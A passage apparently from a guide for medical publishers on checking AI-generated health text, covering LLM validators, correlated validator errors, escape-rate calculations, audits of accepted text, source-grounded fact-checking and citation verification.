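MirageCheck's acceptance rate for wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than the alternative's. The paper's results by dataset give MirageCheck a lower average rate, 39.5%, which makes the reduction 19.4 points. It also rejected almost twice as many right answers as the ordinary check. Withdrawing the same number of approvals at random lowered balanced accuracy on the dataset where the researchers tried it, so the improvement doesn't come from strictness alone. Even so, a validator with a balanced accuracy of 60% is not much use by itself, and the method needed about nine model calls per answer.

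In the five-round revision test, MirageCheck reduced the share of initially wrong answers approved at least once from 87.7% to 42.7%. Average accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. The method stopped the revisions from making the answers worse, but it corrected very little. For MedGemma, false approvals rose on three of the five datasets.

### Does a different model help?

Jin's results suggest that a generator should not check its own work, and a broader comparison by Lu and colleagues supports this. Lu and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when the generator keeps trying until the validator accepts an answer. If 70% of a generator's answers are right, and 80% of those the validator accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. Gains were largest when the generator and validator came from different model families and smallest when a model checked itself.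 The validator accepted more wrong answers when its own answers were more similar to the generator's.

Stronger models made this difference larger. Training in reasoning made models worse at checking themselves and better at checking models from other families. This is compatible with the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models share more errors, because the two studies measure different things. The 60% agreement applies only to questions that both models get wrong, and strong models have fewer of those. A strong validator from another company can therefore catch more errors overall, even though the generator and validator are more likely to share the errors that remain.

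Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of Korean-language software material (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted 150 errors in it. New sessions of the same model then reviewed it, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 items with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The reviewers' ability therefore seems to matter at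 least as much as using different models.

The two models found partly different errors. Of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found, only 35 appeared in both reviews. Both reviews missed another 65, so together they found 57% of the total. If they had missed errors independently, they would have found about 64%.

Results also varied with the material. Every outside model beat every kind of review by Claude on the tutorials, which are the closest to medical articles, but Claude did better on code. An outside model was little help in finding missing functions, the nearest equivalent to an omission. Claude found 19% of them and GPT-5.4 found 21%.

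The headline figures need caution because they come from one of the more successful pairings. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0–42.7%. A program identified which errors each review had found, partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. It may have undercounted the errors found by Claude, because 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. The test also used planted errors rather than natural ones.

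Adding more models helps less if they share the same weaknesses, as with the majority vote in Ghafouri's study, although those six validators came from three model families. The sensible choice for a publisher is a strong validator from a different company than the generator's, with the source in its prompt. The publisher should test the validator on errors editors have found in the generator's drafts before relying on it.

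## How to calculate the share of errors that gets through

An error reaches the reader only if every check lets it through. In a pipeline with one validator and one reviewer, the escape rate is the product of two shares:

escape rate = P(validator misses the error) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the validator missed it)

Suppose a batch of articles contains 10,000 statements, 200 of them wrong, and the validator misses 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 60 errors for the reviewer. These numbers are invented, but 30% is not unusually high. An LLM validator had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% on one set of maths problems, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

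Multiplying the validator's miss rate by the reviewer's can underestimate the share of errors that gets through, because many of the errors the validator misses may also be hard for a person to catch. If the validator misses 60 of 200 errors and the reviewer misses 30% of all errors when working alone, multiplying 30% by 30% gives 9%, or 18 errors. But if the reviewer misses half of the 60 errors left by the validator, 30 get through and the rate is 15%.

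The formula extends to any number of checks. Each new factor is the share that a check misses among the errors that all the earlier checks missed. (Singh and Pawar's survival formula has this form, but they used shares of all the errors instead.)

The product leaves out errors that the validator flags but the reviewer wrongly approves. If the reviewer dismisses 5% of the 140 correct flags, seven more errors get through and the rate rises to 18.5%. Omissions need a separate calculation because validators miss far more of them.

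### Why later checks catch less

Suppose the publisher runs three validators that each miss 30% of errors, and acts on a flag from any of them. If their misses were independent, about 5 of the 200 errors (200 × 0.3³) would get past all three. If the misses had a correlation of 0.3, about 19 would.

The second figure comes from a model in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), which gives each error its own chance, *q*, of getting past the validator. Suppose 100 of the errors are easy to spot, with a *q* of 10%, and the other 100 are hard, with a *q* of 50%. The average is still 30%, and the first check misses 10 easy errors and 50 hard ones. Because the remaining errors are mostly hard, the second check misses 26 of the 60, or 43%.

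For any mix of errors, the share that gets past *k* checks is the average of *q*ᵏ over all the errors, which statisticians call the *k*th moment:

*m*ₖ = E[*q*ᵏ]

For two checks, this average equals the square of the mean of *q* plus its variance. The more the errors differ in difficulty, the more of them get past both checks. Han measures the correlation between two verdicts on the same error as

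ρ = Var(*q*) / [*q̄*(1 − *q̄*)]

where *q̄* is the mean. It is 0 when all errors are equally hard. It is 1 when each error either always fools the validator or never does, in which case a second check adds nothing.

For three or more checks, the result also depends on how *q* is distributed. Han uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), its correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), and the moments are

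*m*ₖ = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] × [(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*a* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)]

A mean of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 give *a* = 0.7 and *b* ≈ 1.63. All three checks miss 0.300 × 0.510 × 0.623 = 9.5% of the 200 errors, or about 19. Each factor is one check's miss rate on the errors that reach it.

| Number of checks | Errors left if independent | Errors left with correlation 0.3 | Miss rate of the last check with correlation 0.3 |
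|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 30% |
| 2 | 18 | 31 | 51% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 19 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.6 | 86% |

If the checks are independent, each one removes 70% of the remaining errors. In the Beta case, the number left eventually falls in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ, so doubling the number of checks removes about two thirds of the remaining errors. A publisher that assumed independence would underestimate the errors left after ten checks by a factor of about 3,000.

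Some errors may get past every validator of a given family every time, for instance if all the validators rely on the same faulty leaflet. If *c* is the share of such errors, *m*ₖ can never fall below *c*. With *c* at 5%, at least ten of the 200 errors get through, however many checks of that family the publisher adds. Han calls this limit on reliability the blind-spot ceiling. Only a different kind of check, such as one that uses another source of evidence, can raise it.

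The underlying idea is much older than language models. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that run several versions of a program in case one fails. They realised that the versions can't fail independently if some inputs are harder than others, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied related mathematics to combinations of fault-finding methods. The same problem occurs when AI agents write the versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports groups of programs that failed on the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages.

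Han has tested the model only on synthetic data. In one simulation, Han fitted it to eight verdicts per error and predicted that 95.4% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. The true figure was 95.3%, while assuming independence gave 99.8%. But the simulated errors followed the Beta distribution by design, so the test shows that the estimation method works if the model is right, not that real validators behave this way.

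### Correlations in real validators

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven small and medium-sized open-weight models judge answers to reasoning questions, ten times per answer, and collected 52,500 verdicts. On the main set of questions, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Larger models did not have noticeably lower correlations.

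If *N* verdicts have correlation ρ, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

Zhang and Martinez's ten verdicts were therefore worth only 1.07 to 1.81. More verdicts would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

The correlation of 0.3 in the worked example looks low for repeated runs of one model. The next table applies Han's Beta model to other correlations, still with 200 errors and an average miss rate of 30%.

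| Correlation | Errors left after three checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 42 |
| 0.93 | 56 |
| 1 | 60 |

At the top of Zhang and Martinez's range, three runs of the same validator would catch only four more errors than one run.

Using different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes, and Han notes that the nine came from seven model families. The formula above gives an average correlation of about 0.44 for these models, which would leave about 26 errors after three checks. This estimate is rough because the correlation between votes may differ from the correlation between misses.

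Redrafting doesn't guarantee an independent chance of catching an error either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a small model's answers to many maths questions, with eight answers per question. An automatic checker's mistakes on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight answers were equivalent to 1.70 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero when the checker only had to handle formatting, such as percent signs, and 0.38 to 0.69 when it had to interpret fractions, roots or other structured expressions. If medical validators behave similarly, one that misjudges a sentence because of its subject may still misjudge it after several redrafts.

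None of these correlations comes from medical text.

### When another check does harm

The calculation so far assumes that validators never flag correct text. In practice, each new check can also reject correct statements, and if it rejects too many, the text that passes gets worse.

Han gives an example in which half of the answers are right. On average, a check accepts 67% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, but both rates vary from answer to answer.

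| Number of checks | Right answers that pass all | Wrong answers that pass all | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

Another check helps only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones. By the sixth check, the wrong answers still present are so convincing that it accepts 78% of them, compared with 76% of the right ones. If *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the Beta parameters for wrong answers, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ those for right answers, the turning point in such a case is

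*k*† = (*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁) / (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Here *k*† is about 4.3, and quality peaks at five checks, the next whole number. If the checks were independent, the share of right answers would keep rising towards 100% with each added check.

If the generator keeps trying until an answer passes, wrongly rejecting a right answer can let an error through, because the replacement may be wrong and still pass. Han suggests that such a rejection only adds time, which seems to understate the harm. If every attempt is a fresh draw from the same mix of right and wrong answers, the accepted answers contain the share of errors shown in the table.

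A publisher normally sends flagged text to an editor or has a model rewrite it, so the harm is different. Suppose each validator wrongly flags 10% of the 9,800 correct statements in the batch of 10,000, with the same correlation of 0.3.

| | One validator | Three validators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 140 | 181 |
| Right statements flagged | 980 | about 2,040 |

The two extra validators find 41 more errors but raise about 1,060 more false alarms, or 26 for each error. If a model automatically rewrites everything flagged, and introduces errors into more than about 4% of the correct statements flagged by mistake, it adds more errors than the 41 it could fix. If an editor handles the flags instead, the extra work leaves less time for the rest of the text.

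### The MedJUDGE review and its formulas

Medical researchers rarely make calculations like these. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies of medical validators. Twenty-seven used only GPT models as validators. Thirteen had no human experts check the validator's judgments, and only two tested whether the validator favoured its own model family. None measured how errors spread through a pipeline with several validators. The larger review of 134 studies by Li and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models were the most common validators.

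To fill the gap, the MedJUDGE review proposes formulas and limits for the combined error of several validators. If each validator gives a wrong verdict with probability *p*, the formula for *k* validators in a row is

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In the review's example, three GPT-4 validators check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. With *p* at 15%, the result is 39%, which the authors take to mean that roughly four in ten summaries contain an undetected evaluation error.

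This is the chance that at least one verdict is wrong, not the chance that an error escapes. A wrong verdict can be a false alarm, and if all three validators look for the same error, it escapes only when all three miss it. With a 15% miss rate and independent misses, an error escapes 0.3% of the time. The result of the review's formula rises with every added validator and is zero when there are none, so a publisher can't use it to judge whether another validator would reduce the errors that readers see.

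A single value of *p* also does not show the difference between false acceptances and false alarms, which was large in Jin and colleagues' medical image tests.

For correlated validators, the review adds a term with the correlation *r*:

P(at least one error) ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ × [1 + *r* × *k*(*k* − 1)/2 × *p*/(1 − *p*)]

Correlation between validators should lower the combined error, because correlated validators tend to make their mistakes on the same summaries, leaving more summaries with none. The review's text says that correlation increases the combined error, but with *p* = 0.15, *k* = 3 and *r* = 0.6, its formula gives 0.19, about half of the 0.39 for independent validators. The size of this fall is less reliable. Han's Beta model gives 0.23 for the same inputs, and when *r* is 1 the review's formula gives 0.06, which is impossible because three identical validators must be wrong as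 often as one, 15% of the time.

The formula for a majority vote of three is closer to what a publisher needs:

P(majority wrong) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

This gives 0.061. The paper's figure of 0.057 leaves out the last term. For correlated validators, the review moves the result towards *p* in proportion to *r*, which gives 0.114 when *r* is 0.6. On these assumptions, a panel of three related models makes only 24% fewer mistakes than a single model but costs three times as much.

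The value of 0.6 has weak support. It comes from the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured on questions both models got wrong, whereas a correlation of errors measures how often the models are wrong on the same questions. Zhang and Martinez's results make 0.6 plausible for repeated runs of one model, but they don't establish it for a medical panel.

The review sets a limit on combined error for each of three levels of clinical risk and recommends no more than three validators in a row. The last column below shows how accurate each of three validators would have to be to meet the limit, according to the review's first formula.

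| Use | Limit on combined error | Highest error rate per validator |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as research and education | 30% | 11.2% |
| Moderate risk, with an indirect effect on patients | 10% | 3.5% |
| High risk, with a direct effect on patient care | 5% | 1.7% |

Three validators, each with the review's own 15% error rate, let through more errors than even the loosest limit allows. The authors based that limit on how often physicians disagree, since the best agreement in one large medical test was 0.73. But this is a poor basis for deciding how many errors a publisher may accept, because doctors often disagree about matters of judgment, while a dose written in milligrams instead of micrograms is wrong.

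Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe the formulas and limits as preliminary and say they need testing on real clinical tasks. For moderate and high risks, they require a five-step audit. One step applies the formulas, but three others are useful without them: measuring each validator's error rate on expert-labelled text, estimating how much the validators' errors overlap, and looking for cases they would all miss, such as rare diseases. A publisher could follow those three steps and then calculate the share of errors that every check misses.

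### Measuring correlation with repeated verdicts

Han's method for estimating ρ starts with real errors made by the generator. Planted errors, or errors from another model, could give a misleading result. The publisher runs the validator at least twice on each error, with some randomness in its output, and counts how often the validator accepts the text.

Suppose the validator judges 100 errors twice. It accepts 15 both times, 30 once and 55 never. It has accepted 60 of 200 times, so *m*₁ is 0.30, and *m*₂, the share accepted both times, is 0.15. The estimate is

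ρ = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / [*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)] = (0.15 − 0.09) / 0.21 ≈ 0.29

With independent verdicts, the validator would have accepted only about nine errors twice.

The collection has to include errors that are hard to find. If it contains only mistakes that the validator or an editor noticed, it will leave out the errors that are hardest to catch, and both the miss rate and the correlation may look lower than they are. A better method is for experts to search a random sample of drafts thoroughly before the validator checks them.

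Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate ρ, but not the ceiling. Han simulated one set of errors in which the validator always missed 10% and another in which it missed 10% of the errors 97% of the time. The results looked almost the same after five verdicts per error and became distinguishable after 50. Repeated verdicts from one validator also don't show how the errors it misses overlap with those missed by another model or a person. To measure this overlap, the publisher has to give both the same errors and count how many they both miss.

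Estimating error rates from the validator's agreement with itself saves the cost of expert labels, but it is risky. Zhang and Martinez tested a standard statistical model that treated repeated verdicts as independent. It underestimated the combined rate of false acceptances and false alarms in all 42 of their settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. Allowing for correlation between verdicts reduced the underestimate. In settings where the validator was at least somewhat better than chance, adding expert labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled items to match the overall mix of right and wrong answers. The labels did not help to identify which of the unlabelled answers were wrong.

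### Correcting the pass rate

A validator's pass rate is not the share of statements that are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct it with error rates from a sample that both people and the validator have judged. If *A* is the share of all statements that pass, *f* the false alarm rate and *m* the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong statements in the draft is

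(1 − *f* − *A*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

In the example with one validator, 8,820 right statements and 60 wrong ones pass, so *A* is 88.8%. If every flag were correct, 11.2% of the draft would be wrong. With *f* = 10% and *m* = 30%, the correction gives (0.90 − 0.888) / 0.60, or 2%, which is the true error rate of the draft.

When errors are rare, the correction is sensitive to small changes in the estimated false alarm rate. If the publisher had estimated that rate as 9% instead of 10%, the answer would have been 3.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the size of the human-labelled sample and a confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data). It also warns against using one model's error rates to correct results for another without a good reason, so a publisher that changes its generator should measure the validator's rates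 again.

### Auditing accepted text

A more direct check is to have experts examine a random sample of the statements that the validator accepted. Even if they find no errors, the true rate may not be zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the upper limit after *n* items without a single event, for a chosen confidence level:

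upper limit = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/*n*)

If the experts find no errors in 300 statements, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of statements gives a quick approximation of this limit. If the experts find one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% allows for about 89 errors among the 8,880 accepted statements, more than the 60 that are actually there. A random sample of 300 would contain none of those 60 about 13% of the time, so a sample with no errors is weak evidence that the validator is good. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the experts would have to check about 3,000 statements and find no errors.

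The calculation assumes that the experts notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 80%, the limit after a clean sample of 300 is about 1.2%. It also assumes that the statements are independent, but an article may repeat the same wrong dose in its introduction, advice and summary. For this reason, 300 statements from ten articles give less information than 300 from 300 different articles. The publisher should choose statements from as many articles as possible, and check a larger share of the statements on doses, interactions and warnings, where an error could do the most harm. It should report the results for these statements separately, because the combined sample would no longer represent the whole batch.

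An audit of accepted text estimates the share of statements that are wrong, but to calculate the escape rate, the publisher also needs to know how many errors the drafts contained. Experts can list every error in a random sample of drafts and keep the list from the reviewers while the drafts go through the normal process. The experts then check which errors remain in the approved text and correct them before publication. If nine of 60 errors remain, the estimated escape rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 26%. If 2% of statements are wrong, finding 60 errors requires checking about 3,000 statements. The same test shows what share of the errors the validator missed and what share of those the reviewer also missed. These are the two factors in the escape-rate formula, so the publisher can calculate it without any assumption about correlation.

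## Checks that use evidence from outside the model

A source-grounded check usually splits the draft into single claims, finds the passage that should support each one, decides whether it does, and blocks or returns whatever lacks support.

Suppose a draft about an invented medicine contains the sentence "Adults can take 400 mg every four hours, up to three times a day." The publisher's guideline gives the same dose and daily limit but an interval of six hours.

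| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The sentence becomes three claims, on the dose, the interval and the daily limit | The claim about the interval loses the word "adults" |
| Find | The search returns the guideline's passage on adults at home | It returns a passage on hospital patients, who may take the medicine every four hours |
| Decide | The model accepts the dose and the daily limit and rejects the interval | The model passes the interval because the rest of the sentence matches |
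| Act | The software holds the sentence and shows the editor the passage | A model rewrites the sentence and changes the dose as well |

Splitting can also produce claims that the original text did not make. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence that listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The model paired them wrongly and produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) uses a stricter format with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen", "may cause" and "GI bleeding". This format makes claims easier to look up in a database but has no separate place for a patient group or a dosing interval.

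For the third step, the instructions need to define what counts as support. Liu and colleagues checked claims against a clinician's summary using a prompt that allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not addressed. They instructed the model not to accept a claim just because it is plausible, and to treat certainty as part of the claim. For example, "vitamin D may prevent pre-eclampsia" in the source contradicts "vitamin D prevents pre-eclampsia" in the draft.

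A claim that the source does not address may still be true. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) makes this point about hospital summaries, where a fact may be missing from the notes the model received. A publisher should still hold back such a claim until an editor finds a source for it or deletes it.

### VeriFact and the patient record

VeriFact compares a summary of a hospital stay with the rest of the patient's record. It splits the record into facts, retrieves up to 50 that relate to each claim in the summary, and uses a model to judge whether they support the claim. In one example, it rejected a summary's claim that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, they had intubated the patient for a procedure.

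Chung and colleagues tested the system on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays, some written by doctors and some by a model. Three clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgment. Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, wrote the AI summaries, split them into claims and checked them.

On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% and 88.5%, respectively, and the paper concludes that VeriFact probably does better than the average clinician. But agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with another individual. If two clinicians each match the consensus 94% of the time and err independently, they agree with each other about 88% of the time. By this rough calculation, VeriFact was about as good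 as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

Most statements in the AI summaries were supported, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how many unsupported ones the system caught. The clinicians found unsupported statements hard to identify. Among AI-written claims that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, average agreement between clinicians was only 34%.

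The number of retrieved facts affected the results more than any other setting, and agreement was still rising at 50 facts. Results were worse for the doctors' own summaries, which contained information missing from the available notes. Even when the researchers asked only whether the record supported a statement, agreement with the consensus was about 79%. The check could also do worse on a correct sentence that a medical editor adds from personal knowledge, because it has nothing to compare the sentence with.

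### Checking answers against guidelines

The system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to a publisher's task. The researchers tested it on questions about cancer and neurology. GPT-4o answers a question from retrieved guideline passages and splits its answer into facts. For each fact, the system retrieves seven new passages, and the model judges the fact true or false. It rewrites the false facts, checks them again up to three times, and then revises the answer.

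Medical raters judged the results on four sets of questions. The researchers had tuned the system on the first set, so the other three are better evidence. The tumour board cases involve real patients whom a panel of cancer specialists had discussed.

| | Prostate cancer (tuning set) | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts flagged | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
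| Right facts flagged | 4% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Flags that were right | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The check raised few false alarms but missed about half of the wrong facts on new questions. These rates are based on few errors, since only about 3% of the 404 facts in the prostate and breast cancer set were hallucinated or inaccurate. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract is for a different model, MedGemma, on the tuning set. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations in the tuning set, 38% in the prostate and breast cancer set and 25% in the tumour board cases.

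Adding examples to the prompts helped the system find more wrong facts but also caused more false alarms. On the tuning set, it found 44% of the wrong facts with no examples, and 95% of its flags were right. With four examples per prompt, it found 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right. Vladika and colleagues preferred the higher detection rate because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss false alarms. In the tumour board cases, however, rewriting turned 17% of the wrongly flagged facts into false ones. A publisher can avoid this by sending flagged claims to an editor instead of a model.

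Self-criticism sometimes improved answers more than checking them against outside evidence. On a separate set of guideline questions, where GPT-4o graded the answers against 1,337 criteria, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's own score by 1.1 points, while asking it to criticise and revise its answer raised the score by 2.9. Recent Gemini models gained about the same from both methods, and two small open-weight models gained more from fact-checking. GPT-4o may have gained more from self-criticism because self-criticism can add missing content, while a claim-by-claim check can only correct what is already there. Checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the first answer.

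### Exact quotations

An editor can check a claim faster if the supporting passage appears with it. The generator can provide this by copying a short quotation from the source after every claim. Ordinary software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and a validator only has to compare the claim with the quotation.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, 222 questions and four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Another model judged whether each quotation, read alone, supported every detail of its claim.

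| | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | The same, after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The guideline therefore supported most of the Claude Opus 5 claims that were classed as unsupported, but the model had quoted too little of it. For the dose sentence, a quotation containing only "400 mg" is exact and relevant, but an editor can't use it to check the interval. A pipeline should search the source again before it reports a claim as unsupported, or editors will spend much of their time checking correct sentences.

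Friedrich and Fuhr (2026), in *MAPLE*, also found that models are better at citing the right sentence than the exact phrase. They tested 11 models on summaries of 152 trial abstracts. On a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken citations, the best model scored 90.9% for sentences, while scores for exact phrases ranged from 66.1% to 84.5%.

### When the source is wrong for the reader

A claim can match its source and still mislead. VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true, including a mistaken diagnosis in an old note that a doctor corrected in a newer one. Software can easily check a document's version and date, but this only shows whether the source is old, not whether it is wrong.

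The passage may also be about different patients from those in the claim. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) includes test cases for this problem. In one, the claim is about the drug olaparib as maintenance after first-line treatment for ovarian cancer, while the passage reports a benefit in women whose cancer had returned. A model can read the result correctly and still apply it to the wrong group. The paper's test for a match covers the patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and time frame. A validator could answer a separate question about each.

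A second source helps only if it adds independent evidence. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines and the main paper from the STRIVE trial. When they asked which of two further papers came from a different trial, the model chose correctly all ten times. When they instead asked it to weigh the evidence, it counted a later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five runs. The same happened with two other drug claims. In two later tests, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four runs in five to none. A publisher can use software to group any papers that give a trial registration number.

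A claim-by-claim check also misses omissions, so a pipeline needs the fact listing that Fox and colleagues tested as well.

### Checking citations

A reference can pass one check and fail the next, so a pipeline needs to ask four separate questions.

| Question | How to check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference exist? | Look up its title or identifier in a database | The identifier belongs to another paper |
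| Is it the right paper? | Compare the draft's title, authors and year with the database record | The paper does not make the claim |
| Does it support the sentence? | Compare the claim with the paper's text | The journal has retracted the paper |
| Has the journal retracted it? | Look up its current status | The paper is wrong, but nobody has retracted it |

Invented references have already reached the literature that publishers draw on. In *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) audited papers published since January 2023, counting a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers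 rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the fake references were on topic and correctly formatted, and carried the names of real researchers.

The audit covered only references with a PubMed number, the identifier used by the main US database of medical papers. According to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, this excluded 23% of references, mostly to websites, books and reports. Articles for patients often cite such sources, so an editor may have to check them by hand.

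Looking up a reference works better than asking a model whether it seems real. *CiteCheck* (2026), which retrieves possible matches and compares them with the reference, was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the best model that judged references from a prompt alone. Tools built on retrieval may also invent fewer references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 citations from a clinical question-answering tool and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the papers supported the tool's claims.

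Models with web search now cite the wrong paper more often than they invent one. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three models write 270 reviews on cardiology topics and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed (preprint summarised in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations*, 2026). They found problems in 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77% of the problems, the PubMed number was valid but led to a different article, while 0.6% were complete inventions. By contrast, Allaf and Ozcan's models, which worked without retrieval, cited identifiers that did not exist.

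A reviewer who only clicks the link will miss this error, because the link works. Software can catch many such cases by comparing the title in the draft with the title in PubMed. Shin and colleagues tested a model that verified each reference in steps, using 270 references that experts had judged. It found 60 of the 62 faulty ones, including every invented or misattributed reference, and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208.

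It is harder to establish whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. SourceCheckup, an early method for testing this in medical answers, uses a model as the judge. Stanford HAI's *Generating medical errors genai and erroneous medical references* reports that 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with retrieval were not supported by the sources it cited, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. GPT-4 is very old, so these rates should not be applied to current models, but the results for recent models in *Verifiable by Construction* suggest that the problem persists.

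Checking whether a paper has been retracted does not require a model, because PubMed marks retracted papers and Crossref, which registers identifiers for publishers, distributes a database of retractions. A paper that supports a claim and has not been retracted may still not fit the reader's situation, so *When fluency outpaces provenance* also considers the source's date, study design and population.

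### Fixed rules

Some checks are simple enough for ordinary software, which gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run.

| Rule | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit: no more than 100 micrograms of vitamin D a day | 10 milligrams | 100 micrograms, where the guideline recommends 10 |
| Unit: vitamin D doses must be in micrograms | "10 mg" | "15 micrograms", the US recommendation |
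| Interaction: text that mentions both sertraline and ibuprofen must mention bleeding | No warning at all | "There is no risk of bleeding" |
| Trial number: NCT and eight digits | NCT0308190, which has seven | A real number that belongs to another trial |
| Score: recalculate the total | A sum that does not add up | A correct sum from a faulty formula |

The last rule applies to scores such as CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for being 75 or older, one for high blood pressure and one for being female. If a draft gives a 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure a score of 3, software can catch the error by adding up the points, which total 4.

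Unlike the others, the interaction rule can find an omission. An editor who knows that every article on supplements in pregnancy needs a warning about cod liver oil can write that rule once, and software can check every draft for the warning.

Rules catch only errors that someone anticipated. Ghafouri's rule-based program missed most of the wrong units. In the dose sentence above, a limit on the total daily amount would not catch the wrong interval, because three doses of 400 mg add up to the permitted 1,200 mg. Software also has to extract the number from the prose before it can apply a rule, and if a model does the extraction, it can make a mistake.

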